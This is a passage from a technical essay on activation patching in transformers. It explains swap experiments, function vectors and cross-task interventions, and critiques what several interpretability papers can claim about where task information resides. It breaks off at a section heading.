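# Swapping Model Parts Across Tasks: What Component Interventions Can and Cannot Show About Where Task Information Lies

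## What a swap experiment is and what it is used to claim

Activation patching is a technique for studying the inside of a neural network. A researcher runs a trained model on one input, saves some of the numbers the model computes along the way, writes them into a run on a different input, and looks at how the output changes. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, list interchange intervention, causal tracing, resample ablation and causal mediation analysis as other names for the technique. These terms come from different papers and overlap heavily. A plainer word is *swap*. The donor run supplies the numbers and the recipient run receives them.

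Interpretability researchers, who study how trained models produce their outputs, use swaps to find out which parts of a model matter for a given behaviour. In some experiments they swap parts between tasks. For example, a researcher might take an internal part from a run in which the model names capital cities, put it into a run in which the model gives antonyms, and treat the change in accuracy as evidence of where the model represents the task. Whether the change supports that conclusion depends on which part the researcher moved, where they put it, and which questions the model then had to answer.

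### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes the architecture for readers with no background in machine learning and presents a browser tool that lets them run swaps themselves. The model first splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words; Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits "Colosseum" into four. A token's place in the sequence is its token position. The model turns each token into a long vector and passes that vector through a stack of layers. The vector at a given layer and position is an activation, and the series of activations at one position, one per layer, is the residual stream. Each layer computes something from the current vector and adds the result to it, so the residual stream is a running total.

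A layer has two kinds of component, attention and the multilayer perceptron (MLP). Attention moves information between positions through several attention heads that work in parallel. Each head has its own pattern of which positions to draw on, but a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. The MLP transforms the vector at each position without using the vectors at other positions. After the last layer, an unembedding step turns the final vector into one raw score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. Normalising the logits gives the probabilities from which the model's next token is chosen.

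A vector swapped in at one layer and position can affect only later layers, and only at that position and the ones after it. The model computes its activations anew for each prompt, while its weights, the parameters set by training, stay the same across prompts.

That second difference explains why researchers look for a task inside an activation. A few-shot prompt contains worked examples ("France → Paris, Japan → Tokyo, Peru →"), and a zero-shot prompt contains only the question ("Peru →"). The model is much more likely to answer "Lima" to the few-shot prompt. Its weights are the same for both prompts, so the examples must have affected the answer through the activations. If a researcher extracts their contribution from a few-shot run and inserts it into a zero-shot run, the model may do the task without examples. The best-known version of this uses function vectors, which researchers build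 from attention-head outputs on few-shot prompts.

### One swap, step by step

The prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and "The Colosseum is in the city of" differ in one fact, so the correct completion is "Paris" for the first and "Rome" for the second.

1. In the donor run, the researcher runs the model on the Eiffel Tower prompt and caches (that is, saves) its activations.
2. The researcher chooses a site, meaning a layer, a token position and a component. It might be the residual stream at layer 20, at the last token of the landmark's name.
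3. In the recipient run, the model processes the Colosseum prompt. When the computation reaches the chosen site, the cached vector overwrites the one that the model has just computed, and everything after that proceeds as usual.
4. For the readout, the researcher compares the scores of "Paris" and "Rome" with their scores in an untouched run on the Colosseum prompt.

Write $h_{\ell,i}(x)$ for the activation at layer $\ell$ and position $i$ when the model processes input $x$, and $f(x)$ for the model's output. With donor prompt $x_d$ and recipient prompt $x_r$, the output of the swapped run is

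$$y_{\text{swap}} = f\big(x_r \,;\; h_{\ell,i} \leftarrow h_{\ell,j}(x_d)\big)$$

The positions $i$ and $j$ can differ because the two landmarks may not have the same number of tokens.

Lincroft and colleagues show this swap in their tool. Copying the layer-20 state at "Tower" into the Colosseum run, at the same layer, changed the prediction from "Rome" to "Paris". The tool can also apply the unembedding step directly to an intermediate vector to show which tokens it is closest to. For the same vector, "France" ranked first and "Paris" third. So later layers processed the vector to produce "Paris", rather than simply reading out a stored "Paris".

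Each swap tests one site, so in practice researchers repeat the swap across layers, positions, components and many pairs of prompts. The output usually falls between the outputs of the two unmodified runs.

The findings of a sweep depend on how the two prompts differ. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this by varying the donor for the Colosseum prompt. A donor in Italian reveals the parts that handle language, but may miss the parts that recall the fact. "The Louvre is in" reveals the parts that handle the landmark. Swapping between "in the city of" and "in the country of" reveals the parts that determine which attribute the model should retrieve. A swap does not reveal components that respond only to what the two prompts share. For example, swapping between a prompt about Angela Merkel and one about Joe Biden will miss components that respond only to the fact that the answer is a country.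 Prompts for two different tasks are a harder case because they seldom differ only in the task. The words, the layout and the kind of answer tend to change too, and the swap carries all of those differences.

### Where the method came from

The idea comes from causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics that separates the ways a cause produces its effect. Suppose a drug for a disease gives some patients headaches, and the aspirin they take for the headaches also affects the disease. The drug then has a direct effect on the disease and an indirect effect through aspirin, the mediator. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) treated neurons and attention heads as mediators between a model's input and its output.

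Their running example concerns gender bias. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of about 3.1% and "she" about 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse" the ratio rose to about 13.1. The total effect is the proportional change, 13.1/0.14 − 1, or roughly 92.6. To obtain the indirect effect of one component, the researchers left "nurse" in the prompt and set that component alone to the value it takes under "man":

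$$\text{indirect effect} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{y(\text{nurse prompt, component from the "man" run})}{y(\text{nurse prompt})} - 1\right]$$

This is effectively a swap, though it isn't called one. In GPT-2 small, altering the attention patterns of ten heads on a related set of sentences matched the effect of altering all 144.

Interchange interventions use the same operation to test a hypothesis stated in advance. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) imagine a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that it first adds the first two and stores their sum at a location $L_1$. If so, a run on (1, 2, 3) that receives the $L_1$ vector from a run on (4, 5, 6) should output 4 + 5 + 3 = 12, which neither run outputs on its own. The hypothesis holds if the prediction is correct for every pair of inputs, a much stricter test than whether the output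 changed. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) traces the method to papers by Geiger and colleagues from 2020 and 2021, and covers versions for variables that the network spreads over several components.

Causal tracing is the variant best known from work on factual knowledge. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, took 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly, with an average probability of 27.0% for the right answer. They then spoiled the input by adding random noise to the tokens that name the subject, and restored the original activation at one layer and one token at a time. When they restored the most effective activation at the subject's last token, the probability of the right answer averaged 19.5%. The procedure is still in use. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies it to models that generate text by filling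 in masked tokens, and reports the outcome as a recovery fraction:

$$100 \times \frac{P_{\text{restored}} - P_{\text{corrupted}}}{P_{\text{clean}} - P_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

Zero means the swap did no better than the corrupted run, and 100 means it fully restored the original prediction. Other measures exist, and the choice of measure can change the result.

### Content, sites and evaluation task

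A cross-task experiment has more variables than the Colosseum example, so we use a notation with a slot for each. Let A(q, c, s) be the accuracy on evaluation task q when content from task c goes into the sites selected for task s. The content is a vector or a set of weights. The list of receiving sites is often called a mask, and researchers usually select a separate mask for each task. In the matched case, A(capitals, capitals, capitals), researchers write capital-city content into the capital-city sites and test the model on capital-city questions. Three comparisons each change one slot of the matched case.

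| What changes | Comparison | Question it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Content | A(q, q, q) against A(q, c, q) | Does it matter which task the content came from? |
| Sites | A(q, q, q) against A(q, q, s) | Does it matter where the content goes? |
| Evaluation task | A(q, q, q) against A(q′, q, q) | Does the effect extend to other tasks? |

A result is hard to interpret when a design changes two slots together. Suppose a researcher writes antonym content at antonym sites, tests on capitals, and finds low accuracy. This measurement, A(capitals, antonyms, antonyms), differs from the matched case in both content and sites, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed to the drop. Calling it "transfer of the antonym component" hides the problem, because "component" then means both the vector and the sites where it is written.

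Four operations fit this notation, and papers do not always distinguish them. An activation swap replaces the recipient's activation. An injection adds or blends a vector into the activation, as in $h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ is the strength, so the original value remains part of the sum. A mask swap writes the same content at the sites selected for another task. A weight swap replaces some of the model's parameters, for example one layer's matrices with those of another model, and so changes the computation on every later prompt.

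### Five claims

Say that writing capital-city content into a set of ten attention heads raises zero-shot accuracy on capitals. At least five different conclusions might follow, roughly in order of strength:

1. The heads influence the output.
2. Inserting the content there is sufficient for the model to do the task in the tested setting.
3. The heads are necessary: disrupting them destroys performance on prompts that the model otherwise gets right.
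4. The model normally uses these heads for the task, in ordinary runs that nobody has edited.
5. The task information lies in these heads and not elsewhere.

Influence is easy to show, because a swap that merely damages the output also counts. Sufficiency is harder to show, but it can also reveal little about where information is stored. Meng and colleagues note that restoring the final activation at the last token fully recovers the original scores. This must happen, because the logits depend only on that vector. The site is therefore sufficient, but that is not evidence that the model stores its geographical knowledge there.

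Testing whether a part is necessary requires a different experiment, which removes something from a working run. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither sufficiency nor necessity implies the other, so the middle of the list is only loosely ordered. A sufficient part may be unnecessary because a second route does the job equally well, and a necessary part may achieve nothing on its own.

A claim about normal use concerns runs without intervention, so a swap alone cannot establish it. The injected vector might produce the right answers by a path that the model rarely takes when it processes worked examples. Evidence for normal use has to show that the injected content resembles what the heads produce on ordinary prompts, and that the later layers respond to both in the same way.

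The claim of exclusive location requires the most evidence, because it covers every site that the experiment did not test. Taken literally, it is very unlikely to hold in the residual stream, because each layer adds to a running total and information present after layer 12 will often still be there after layer 13. Researchers who say that a task "lives in" some layers generally mean something weaker but still useful, perhaps that swaps work better there than at the other sites they tried.

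### Pearl's hierarchy and the gap between evidence and claim

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that interpretability papers often draw causal conclusions stronger than their evidence supports. They sort these conclusions using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's three rungs of causal questions. The first rung, association, covers which things occur together. The second, intervention, covers what happens on average when someone changes something. The third, counterfactuals, covers what would have happened in a particular case had something been different. Evidence from one rung does not justify claims on the rung above.

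Joshi and colleagues' main example is refusal, in which a model declines harmful requests. If a classifier can predict refusals from the activations at some layer, that is association. It shows that refusal can be decoded there, but not that the layer computes it. They cite a case from the language model BERT in which a classifier recovered parts of speech from the activations with over 97% accuracy, yet removing that information hardly affected how well the model predicted words. If overwriting the activations makes the model refuse more often, that is intervention. It shows an effect under the tested conditions, but not that the researcher has found *the* refusal mechanism or that the effect will survive a new kind of attack. The counterfactual question is which change to the activations would have made the model refuse a particular prompt that it complied with.

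Swaps belong to the middle rung. On this account, they support claims of influence and sufficiency on average over the tested prompts. Joshi and colleagues place necessity on the counterfactual rung because it concerns what a specific run would have done without the part. They argue that answering this requires a structural model of the system that specifies what stays fixed while the part changes, which a swap alone does not provide.

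The last step is open to doubt. Vig and colleagues had pointed out that neural networks avoid the usual obstacle to counterfactuals. A doctor cannot give the same patient drug A and drug B under identical conditions, but a researcher can rerun the same prompt with and without an edit. If a transformer's weights are fixed and its output is not sampled at random, there are no hidden circumstances to infer, and the edited run shows what the model would have produced on that prompt under that edit. The objection has little force against a claim that narrow, but it matters again when the claim is about a mechanism or a concept. "These heads carry the capital-city task" goes beyond any list of edited runs, and several incompatible accounts of the heads may fit the same list. Joshi and colleagues treat this as a separate failure, an identification gap, which can remain even when the evidence is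 on the correct rung. This gap is the more serious of the two problems for claims of normal use and exclusive location.

To estimate how common the mismatch is, they annotated 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, assigning one rung to the method and one to the wording of each claim. In 53.5% of the claims, the wording was on a higher rung than the method. Typically, these claims described a swap result (intervention) with phrases such as "encodes" or "the circuit", which they coded as counterfactual. Papers on circuit discovery, the search for the set of components behind a behaviour, had the highest average mismatch rate, 64%. The mismatch was no more common in abstracts than in the rest of the text.

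The percentage is less trustworthy than the pattern. A language model made the primary annotations, with human oversight, and hedges such as "may encode" did not lower a claim's rung. When the researchers stopped counting gaps that rested only on a definite article or a conventional verb, the rate fell to 47.0%, and they give 47–54% as the robust range. That range looks too narrow, because when seven language models classified the same claims from the same instructions, the share they marked as overstated ranged from 34% to 66%. The paper also classifies "encodes" inconsistently. Its annotation rules put the word on the counterfactual rung, but its checklist for other researchers lists "X encodes Y" as an association. Joshi and colleagues say that the figure measures how readers could interpret the wording and is not evidence against the underlying findings.

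## What the injected content carries besides the task

In A(q, c, s), c records which task the content came from, but not what the vector contains. Few-shot prompts about capital cities share more than the relation between a country and its capital. Every answer is a city name that comes directly after an arrow, and the model always answers at the end of a list. A vector taken from those prompts can carry any of these features, and most of them could raise accuracy on a capitals question.

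### Building a function vector

The simplest content to inject is a whole layer's activation. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023), Todd, Li and colleagues ran the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J on few-shot antonym prompts and averaged one layer's activations at the last token. They added this average at the same layer while the model processed a new word with no examples. At layer 12, the model gave the correct antonym 24.3% of the time. Hendel, Geva and Globerson independently studied the effect of such layer states on other models and tasks in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (2023). Researchers usually call these states *task vectors*, although some use the same term for a change to a model's weights.

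Function vectors narrow the content to the outputs of a few attention heads. Todd and colleagues build one for a task $t$ as follows.

1. They run the model on few-shot prompts for the task, keeping only prompts that it answers correctly. For each head $j$ in each layer $\ell$, they average the head's output at the last token. Call this average $\bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j}$.
2. They make shuffled-label prompts $\tilde p$, which pair each input with a random answer: "France → Tokyo, Japan → Paris, Peru →".
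3. They run the model on a shuffled prompt, replace one head's output with its average from step 1, and record how much the probability of the correct answer $y$ rises:

$$\text{indirect effect} = P\big(y \mid \tilde p\,;\; a_{\ell j} \leftarrow \bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j}\big) - P\big(y \mid \tilde p\big)$$

4. They average this over prompts and over all tasks, which gives each head an average indirect effect (AIE), and select the heads with the highest values. For GPT-J they take ten heads out of 448.
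5. They add up the average outputs of the selected heads $\mathcal{A}$:

$$v_t = \sum_{(\ell, j) \in \mathcal{A}} \bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j}$$

6. They add $v_t$ to the residual stream at the last token of a zero-shot prompt, at a single layer about a third of the way through the model.

The search for heads therefore uses swaps, and the final test uses an injection. Over six tasks, injecting the function vector raised GPT-J's zero-shot accuracy from 5.5% to 57.5%, while adding a layer average raised it only to 9.5%. In Llama 2 70B, the function vector raised accuracy from 8.2% to 83.8%. These percentages cover only questions the model answers correctly when given ten examples, so they measure how much of an existing ability the vector restores.

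The shuffled prompts are a clever control because they keep the layout, the answer words and the number of examples, and break only the pairing of inputs with answers. The features they keep seem to help, since GPT-J answers 39.1% of questions correctly on shuffled prompts, against 5.5% with no examples, though part of that gain may come from the model guessing the task despite the wrong answers. A head that contributes only the layout should add little in step 3, because the shuffled prompt already supplies it.

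But this control applies only to the choice of heads, not to the vector. Step 5 adds up each head's full average output rather than the difference between its outputs on correct and shuffled prompts. If a head is chosen because it helps with the pairing, the vector also includes whatever else that head writes at the last token.

Averaging removes some of this. Each prompt asks about a different country, so the average retains little of the specific answer "Lima". The choice of examples matters more when the vector comes from a single prompt, as in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* by Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026). They blocked attention so that the last token could read only one example and the query, and extracted a vector for that example alone. A weighted sum of these single-example vectors closely matched the vector for the full prompt (average cosine similarity of at least 0.925), and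 injecting the sum recovered most of the full vector's accuracy.

A vector labeled "antonym" is roughly a blend of what its examples contributed, and some examples fit more than one rule. Wang and colleagues built prompts in which two thirds of the examples were ambiguous, fitting, for instance, both a rule that changes a word's characters and a rule that copies the word unchanged. The function-vector heads attended more to the unambiguous examples, especially when information could also pass between examples, but they still gave some attention to the ambiguous ones.

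### Answers and answer sets

The simplest thing a vector can carry besides the task is the answer, so researchers test on questions that the donor prompts did not ask. Answer words can also come from the recipient prompt. In *Gathered, Not Admitted*, Mazaheri (2026) studies how models represent the language of a passage, using prompts with a small table that pairs language names with symbols. If only some conditions included the table, comparisons between conditions would partly measure whether the correct language name appeared in the prompt. Mazaheri therefore prints the table in every condition. Deliberately leaving it out of some conditions inflated the main effect by 26%.

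The set of valid answers is harder to exclude, because averaging over questions preserves it. Todd and colleagues applied the unembedding step directly to their function vectors. The top tokens for the country–capital vector were "Moscow", "Bangkok", "Paris", "London" and "Madrid", and the past-tense vector gave past-tense verbs. The antonym vector gave words such as "lesser", "counterpart" and "negate", which suggest reversal but are not a list of answers.

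To find out how much of the effect this vocabulary explains, they built new vectors that decode to the same top 100 tokens as the originals, with the same relative probabilities, and injected those instead.

| Task | Zero-shot accuracy, original vector | Accuracy, vector rebuilt from its top 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Country–capital | 83.2% | 58.1% |
| Singular–plural | 47.0% | 23.3% |
| Antonym | 48.2% | 4.8% |
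| Capitalise | 70.5% | 5.7% |
| English–French | 44.7% | 4.8% |
| Present–past | 19.7% | 4.4% |

For capitals, a vector built only to favour likely answers recovered more than half of the accuracy. A plausible reason is that the question supplies the rest. GPT-J already associates Peru with Lima, so a vector that raises the scores of capital cities in general may leave Lima on top. This can't work for antonyms, since almost any adjective is the antonym of something. High accuracy on capitals is therefore weak evidence that the vector carries the mapping from countries to capitals, while high accuracy on antonyms is better evidence for a mapping. The figures are rough. The 58.1% result for capitals has a spread of 18.5 points over random seeds, and a vector that matched all 50,000 tokens did worse on capitals (29.0%) than the one that matched 100.

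In GPT-2 small, an injected vector can carry the set of possible answers without the mapping from country to capital. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, injected a country–capital vector (a function-vector variant described below) into zero-shot prompts. The model named a capital city on all 120 test questions, but essentially never the right one.

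They also decoded the vector to see whether it had stored only the capitals in the donor prompts. Those capitals had a median rank of 9 in the vocabulary, compared with 37 for capitals reserved for testing, 34 for capitals in neither group, and about 21,000 for unrelated words. The vector therefore covered capitals in general but slightly favored those in the donor prompts, which the model tended to output. This result would count as a complete success if scored by how many outputs were capital cities, even though none of the answers were correct.

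### Background activity, format and position

A head writes something at the last token whatever the prompt is about. Adler and colleagues remove an estimate of this ordinary output. Their prompts end in a colon, so they take a head's average output at the final colon of a task's few-shot prompts, and subtract what the head would be expected to write at a colon in general text:

$$r_{\ell j} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{task prompts}}\big[a_{\ell j}\big] - \hat a_{\ell j}(\text{colon})$$

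The second term is a prediction from the head's average attention over a large corpus. The variant injected into GPT-2 sums these differences over the selected heads. The ordinary sum of head outputs produced no capitals in that model.

In Gemma-2-2B, the benefit of subtracting background activity depended on which heads were used. With heads selected by AIE, the subtraction raised accuracy from 57% to 82% on antonyms, from 47% to 87% on past tense and from 7% to 38% on currencies. It also helped with languages and translation, and left capitals at 91%. With the heads that had the largest difference $r$, it lowered accuracy on four tasks by 3 to 12 points, and the other two stayed at 1% or below. Most of those losses are within the margin of error. Background activity evidently can mask the useful content, but subtracting it doesn't reliably improve accuracy.

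The subtraction also leaves some shared activity in place. A colon in a list of word pairs differs from a colon in a news article, so anything that the heads write for word lists in general remains in the vector. A closer comparison is a second task in the same layout. Todd and colleagues do something like this when they combine vectors for tasks on lists. Given "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France", one task is to copy the first item (Italy), another to give the capital of the first item (Rome), and a third to copy the last item (France). They then compute

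$$v_{\text{last-capital}} = v_{\text{last-copy}} + v_{\text{first-capital}} - v_{\text{first-copy}}$$

and test whether GPT-J now answers "Paris". The combined vector reached 60%, against 15% for a vector extracted directly from last-capital prompts and 32% for the model with ten examples. This suggests that the first-capital vector holds two partly separable contents, the position of the item and the operation on it. It does not hold for every task. For translating the last item, the combination reached only 6%, below the 16% of the directly extracted vector.

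Todd and colleagues tested whether function vectors depend on the layout of the donor prompts by changing the layout of the recipient. Across 20 other templates, zero-shot accuracy averaged 40.0% with the vector and 6.2% without it, though it varied a lot between cases. In the sentence "The word 'x', means", the antonym vector raised the share of correct antonyms from 1.5% to 55.2%. So the vector's effect doesn't require the original arrows or line breaks. The vector may still favor a kind of output, and the result of any test between two tasks depends partly on whether they accept the same kind. The English–French vector sometimes made GPT-J continue the sentence in French after translating the word, so the injected content included something like "write in French" as well as the word-by-word task in the examples.

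### Donors that differ in one variable

Decoding and subtraction try to sort out the content after extraction. Another approach is to choose the donor so that it differs from the recipient in only one respect. (Experiments on factual recall can do this with donors that share only the subject or only the relation of a fact.)

Arithmetic makes this easy to control. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, trained small transformers to give one digit of a number $N$ when it is written in base $B$. The variable $D$ says which digit, counting from zero on the right, and the answer is

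$$y = \left\lfloor \frac{N}{B^D} \right\rfloor \bmod B$$

The network may compute the quotient $N/B^D$ as an intermediate step. Linear probes, which are linear regressions from activations to a quantity of interest, supported this hypothesis. They recovered the quotient at the token that states $D$ with $R^2 = 0.96$.

Darade and Thorat then replaced, at every layer, the information that the output positions read from this token through attention. They used three donors for each recipient, differing only in $N$, only in $B$ or only in $D$. If the output positions were reading the quotient, all three changes should affect the answer, because the quotient depends on all three variables. The network still gave its original answer every time with the $N$ and $B$ donors, but it gave the donor's answer in 99.84% of cases with the $D$ donors. The quotient can be decoded from the token's activation,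 but the output positions read only the digit position from it. A single donor that differed in all three variables would have produced a successful swap without ruling out the quotient hypothesis.

The conclusion covers one route in small networks trained only for this task, and a quotient could still be computed elsewhere. Language prompts can also rarely be separated into variables this cleanly. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had to approximate that separation in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*. They asked Gemma-3-27B to choose one of two tasks to carry out. The donor prompt listed the same two tasks in the opposite order, and they swapped the activations at the marker that closes the user's turn. This flipped the model's choice in 56.9% of 9,611 cases.

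A follow-up on 200 of the prompts varied what the donor and recipient had in common. The flip rate was about 84% when they shared the same tasks and labels, and 75% when the recipient called the tasks "1" and "2" instead of "A" and "B", so the swap carried more than the answer's letter. The rate fell to 31% when the recipient contained two unrelated tasks. Gilg and colleagues, who call this evidence tentative, attribute the 31% to a position signal ("pick the second one") and the remaining 53 points to a signal that identifies the preferred task. In their account, the flip is reliable when the preferred task is present because both signals point to the same choice.

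This account has a problem because reversing the order puts the other task in the slot the donor run chose, so a signal for the slot and a signal for the task point in opposite directions. If the model prefers the same task in both orders, the slot signal produces a flip and the task signal prevents one. If it prefers the same slot in both orders, these effects are reversed. The drop from 84% to 31% shows that the effect depends heavily on the recipient's tasks, but this may be because the donor's activation fits badly into a run on unrelated text. Splitting the results by which slot and which task the donor run had chosen would help distinguish these explanations. The 84% baseline is also well above the rate for the full set, so these results describe those 200 prompts and not the model's choices in general.

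Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) applies the same idea at a finer scale, using features. These are directions in activation space that an auxiliary model learns, and they often correspond to a recognisable concept. On prompts that ask for the opposite of a word, the researchers separately replaced the features for the operation (antonym or synonym), the operand (the word itself) and the output language, and each replacement changed the answer accordingly. This is closer to changing a single variable than swapping a whole activation is. But it depends on the researchers grouping and labelling the features correctly, and on an auxiliary model that only approximates the original.

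### Late layers and nearly finished answers

The information in the injected content also changes with depth. The final activation at the last token determines the output, and activations one or two layers earlier may already encode much of the answer. A successful late swap may therefore show only that the donor run had already computed its answer.

Mazaheri's tables can help show whether a swap carries an answer or the variable behind it. Suppose the recipient prompt contains a Japanese passage and a table with "Japanese → K" and "Swedish → V", and the question is which symbol matches the passage's language. The donor prompt has a Swedish passage and a different table. If the swap carries the language, the model should look up Swedish in the recipient's table and answer "V", which appears nowhere in the donor prompt. If the swap carries a finished answer, the model should favour the symbol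 paired with Swedish in the donor's table.

In Qwen3.6-27B, which has 64 layers, swapping the residual stream had no detectable effect of this kind up to layer 33. At layer 36, the predicted symbol was 11 points more common than the other wrong symbols, and from layer 39 to layer 45 the gap was 23 to 40 points. The share of runs that still gave the recipient's correct answer fell from 92% without a swap to 81% at layer 36, about 54% at layers 39 and 42, and 19% by layer 48. Mazaheri treats only layers 36 to 42 as interpretable. On this reading, a swap in deeper layers replaces all of the late computation, so the donor's symbol appears without any transfer of the language variable.

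The worry is justified, but I doubt that falling accuracy can confirm it. If the language transferred perfectly, accuracy would also fall to zero, because the model would always answer "V" and the recipient's correct answer is "K". And if "V" is absent from the donor prompt, it can't be the donor's finished answer. Counting how often the model gives the donor's own symbol is a more direct check. Mazaheri scores a forced choice among four candidate answers, which misses that symbol unless it is one of the four.

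### Task types or category words

*Task Schema and Binding* (Kim, 2025) discusses both the answer set and the finished answer. Kim argues that learning from examples in a prompt has two separable parts. The *schema* is the type of task, such as "match a name to a sport". The *binding* is a particular pair, such as Tim and basketball.

To locate the schema, Kim ran models on four examples of a task and swapped the output of an MLP at the last token, in layers between about 75% and 92% of the way through the model. Some donors came from the same category of task as the recipient and others from a different one, such as names and foods. The measure was the total probability of a fixed list of words $\mathcal{T}$ from the category (50 words in the case of food):

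$$P_{\text{category}} = \sum_{w \in \mathcal{T}} P(w \mid \text{prompt})$$

Kim then computed a recovery fraction, where 100% is the effect of the examples in an ordinary run. In the name–sport task, recovery averaged 113.8% across eight models for same-category donors and 0.9% for different-category donors. The gap was large in every model, with same-category values ranging from 89.2% in Falcon-7B to 148.6% in OPT-1.3B. Kim concludes that late MLPs encode the abstract type of task.

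A simpler explanation predicts the same numbers. An MLP's output $m$ goes into the residual stream, and if we ignore the remaining layers and the final normalisation, it changes the logit of each word $w$ by

$$\Delta z_w = u_w \cdot m$$

where $u_w$ is the unembedding vector of that word. Suppose that $m$ simply points towards sports words. A donor from another sports prompt then raises the same words and preserves the effect, while a donor from a food prompt raises food words and the effect disappears. No part of the model needs to represent "match a name to a sport", and the measure, which adds up category words without asking whether the answer is right, can't tell the difference. GPT-2's capital vector, which never gave the right capital, would do very well on it.

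The location of Kim's sites also fits this explanation. Todd and colleagues found that function vectors lose most of their effect when injected in late layers, and inferred that the vector starts a computation that later layers have to carry out. Kim's sites are in the last quarter of the network, where little computation remains. Kim suggests that values above 100% occur because the donor provides a purified version of the schema, but they would also occur if the donor happened to promote sports words more strongly than the recipient's own MLP. On a task that matches letters to numbers, the gap between the two kinds of donor reached 520% in OPT-1.3B, which is hard to interpret as a share of anything preserved.

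Kim has better evidence from an injection experiment that measures the probability of the correct answer. In Llama-2-7B, a vector from prompts that match animals to their sounds raised the probability of the correct sound on zero-shot prompts from 0.32% to 68.5%. A vector from another task gave 0.51%, and a random vector of equal size gave 2.40%. The model must be using the question, since the correct sound depends on the animal. As with the capitals, though, a vector that raises the probability of animal sounds in general would probably also produce "moo" when the prompt is about a cow.

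Kim's experiment shows that vectors from two separate sets of examples of the same task are nearly interchangeable. It doesn't test vector arithmetic, though Kim offers it partly as such a test, because the computed vector $A + (B_1 - A)$ equals $B_1$.

Comparing two tasks with the same inputs and the same set of answers would be more informative, because a vector that only promotes numbers would not distinguish between, for example, "give the next number" and "give the previous number".

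### Why a double dissociation needs four results

Kim's second claim is that schema and binding are separate mechanisms. The evidence is a double dissociation, a term from neuropsychology. If one patient loses speech but keeps comprehension, speech might simply be easier to damage. If another loses comprehension but keeps speech, that explanation fails, and there is good reason to think the two abilities depend on different things. The argument requires testing both abilities in both patients.

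In swap experiments, the two interventions take the place of the patients, and each needs a result for both schema and binding. Kim reports two of these four results.

| Swap | Shift towards the donor's category | Donor's exact word becomes the top prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Late MLP output | 100% of trials | No result |
| Residual stream after layer 22 | No result | 62% of trials |

The gap between 100% and 62% could arise from a single mechanism. Any shift towards food words counts as success in the first column, whereas the second requires one particular word to rank first. The first test is more lenient, so it would give a higher number even if both swaps moved the same information equally well. Results for the empty cells would distinguish this from two mechanisms. A double dissociation would require the MLP swap to shift the category without transferring the exact word, and the residual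 swap to transfer the exact word without shifting the category.

The second of those is unlikely with these sites, because the residual stream after layer 22 already includes the outputs of the late MLPs up to that layer. A swap that replaces it should also move whatever those MLPs contributed, including the schema. At best, the experiment could find that the residual swap moves both schema and binding while the MLP swap moves only one, but that might just mean binding needs more of the activation than schema does.

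In the binding experiment, Tim plays basketball in the donor prompt and tennis in the recipient prompt. Both are sports, so the category stays the same whatever the swap carries. The swap is also made at layer 22, the second-to-last layer of OPT-1.3B, so it may well be moving the word "basketball" as a nearly finished answer rather than a stored association between Tim and basketball.

Kim's explanation for the 38% of failures is also inconsistent. The paper attributes them to strong prior knowledge, and a passage on content filtering cites success rates of 41.7% for high-prior targets and 83.3% for low-prior ones. In the results that passage draws on, the two figures are reversed.

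A proper test would use sites that don't overlap, such as attention head outputs and MLP outputs. It would need some donors that differ from the recipient only in category, some that differ only in the specific pairing, and some that differ in both. It would score every swap by the probability of the category and the probability of the exact word. Arbitrary pairings, such as Tim and his sport, would be best because the model can't fill them in from its training.

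## Swapping the places that receive the content

A researcher can test whether the receiving sites matter by keeping the content and the questions fixed and changing only s, the task whose mask decides where the content goes. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) did this with 57 tasks in *Soft Head Selection for Injecting ICL-Derived Task Embeddings*. They mainly wanted a model to perform a task without examples in its prompt, and with far fewer trained parameters than fine-tuning methods use. They named their method SITE, for "Soft head-selection for ICL-derived Task Embeddings" (ICL is in-context learning), so the name doesn't refer to receiving sites.

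### How SITE selects heads

Most of the experiments use Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 attention heads (32 in each of its 32 layers). For each task, the method works as follows.

1. The researchers run the model on 50 few-shot prompts of ten examples each and average every head's output at the last token. This gives one vector $t^{(\ell,h)}$ for head $h$ in layer $\ell$.
2. They give each head a selection weight $\alpha^{(\ell,h)}$ between 0 and 1. When the model processes a zero-shot prompt, they blend the head's own output $o^{(\ell,h)}$ at the last token with the stored vector:

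$$o^{(\ell,h)} \leftarrow \big(1-\alpha^{(\ell,h)}\big)\, o^{(\ell,h)} + \alpha^{(\ell,h)}\, t^{(\ell,h)}$$

3. All 1,024 weights start at 0.5. Over 400 steps of gradient descent, the researchers adjust them to raise the probability of the correct answer on training questions. The model's parameters and the stored vectors stay fixed.
4. At test time they apply the blend once, at the last token of the prompt, and let the model generate its answer.

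A weight of 0 leaves the head's output unchanged, and a weight of 1 replaces it completely. The 57 tasks come from the collection that Todd and colleagues assembled for function vectors, and range from antonyms to picking the last word in a list. SITE averaged 90.0% on test questions across all the tasks. The same model scored 9.9% with no examples and 76.8% with ten examples in the prompt.

After training, most of the weights were close to 0 or 1, so Park and colleagues converted them into yes-or-no masks that select every head with a weight above 0.5. The masks select about half of the 1,024 heads, so a SITE mask is much larger than the set of ten heads used for GPT-J's function vectors. Completely replacing the outputs of the selected heads is a swap in the strict sense, and it is only slightly less accurate than the blend.

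### The selected heads and the rest

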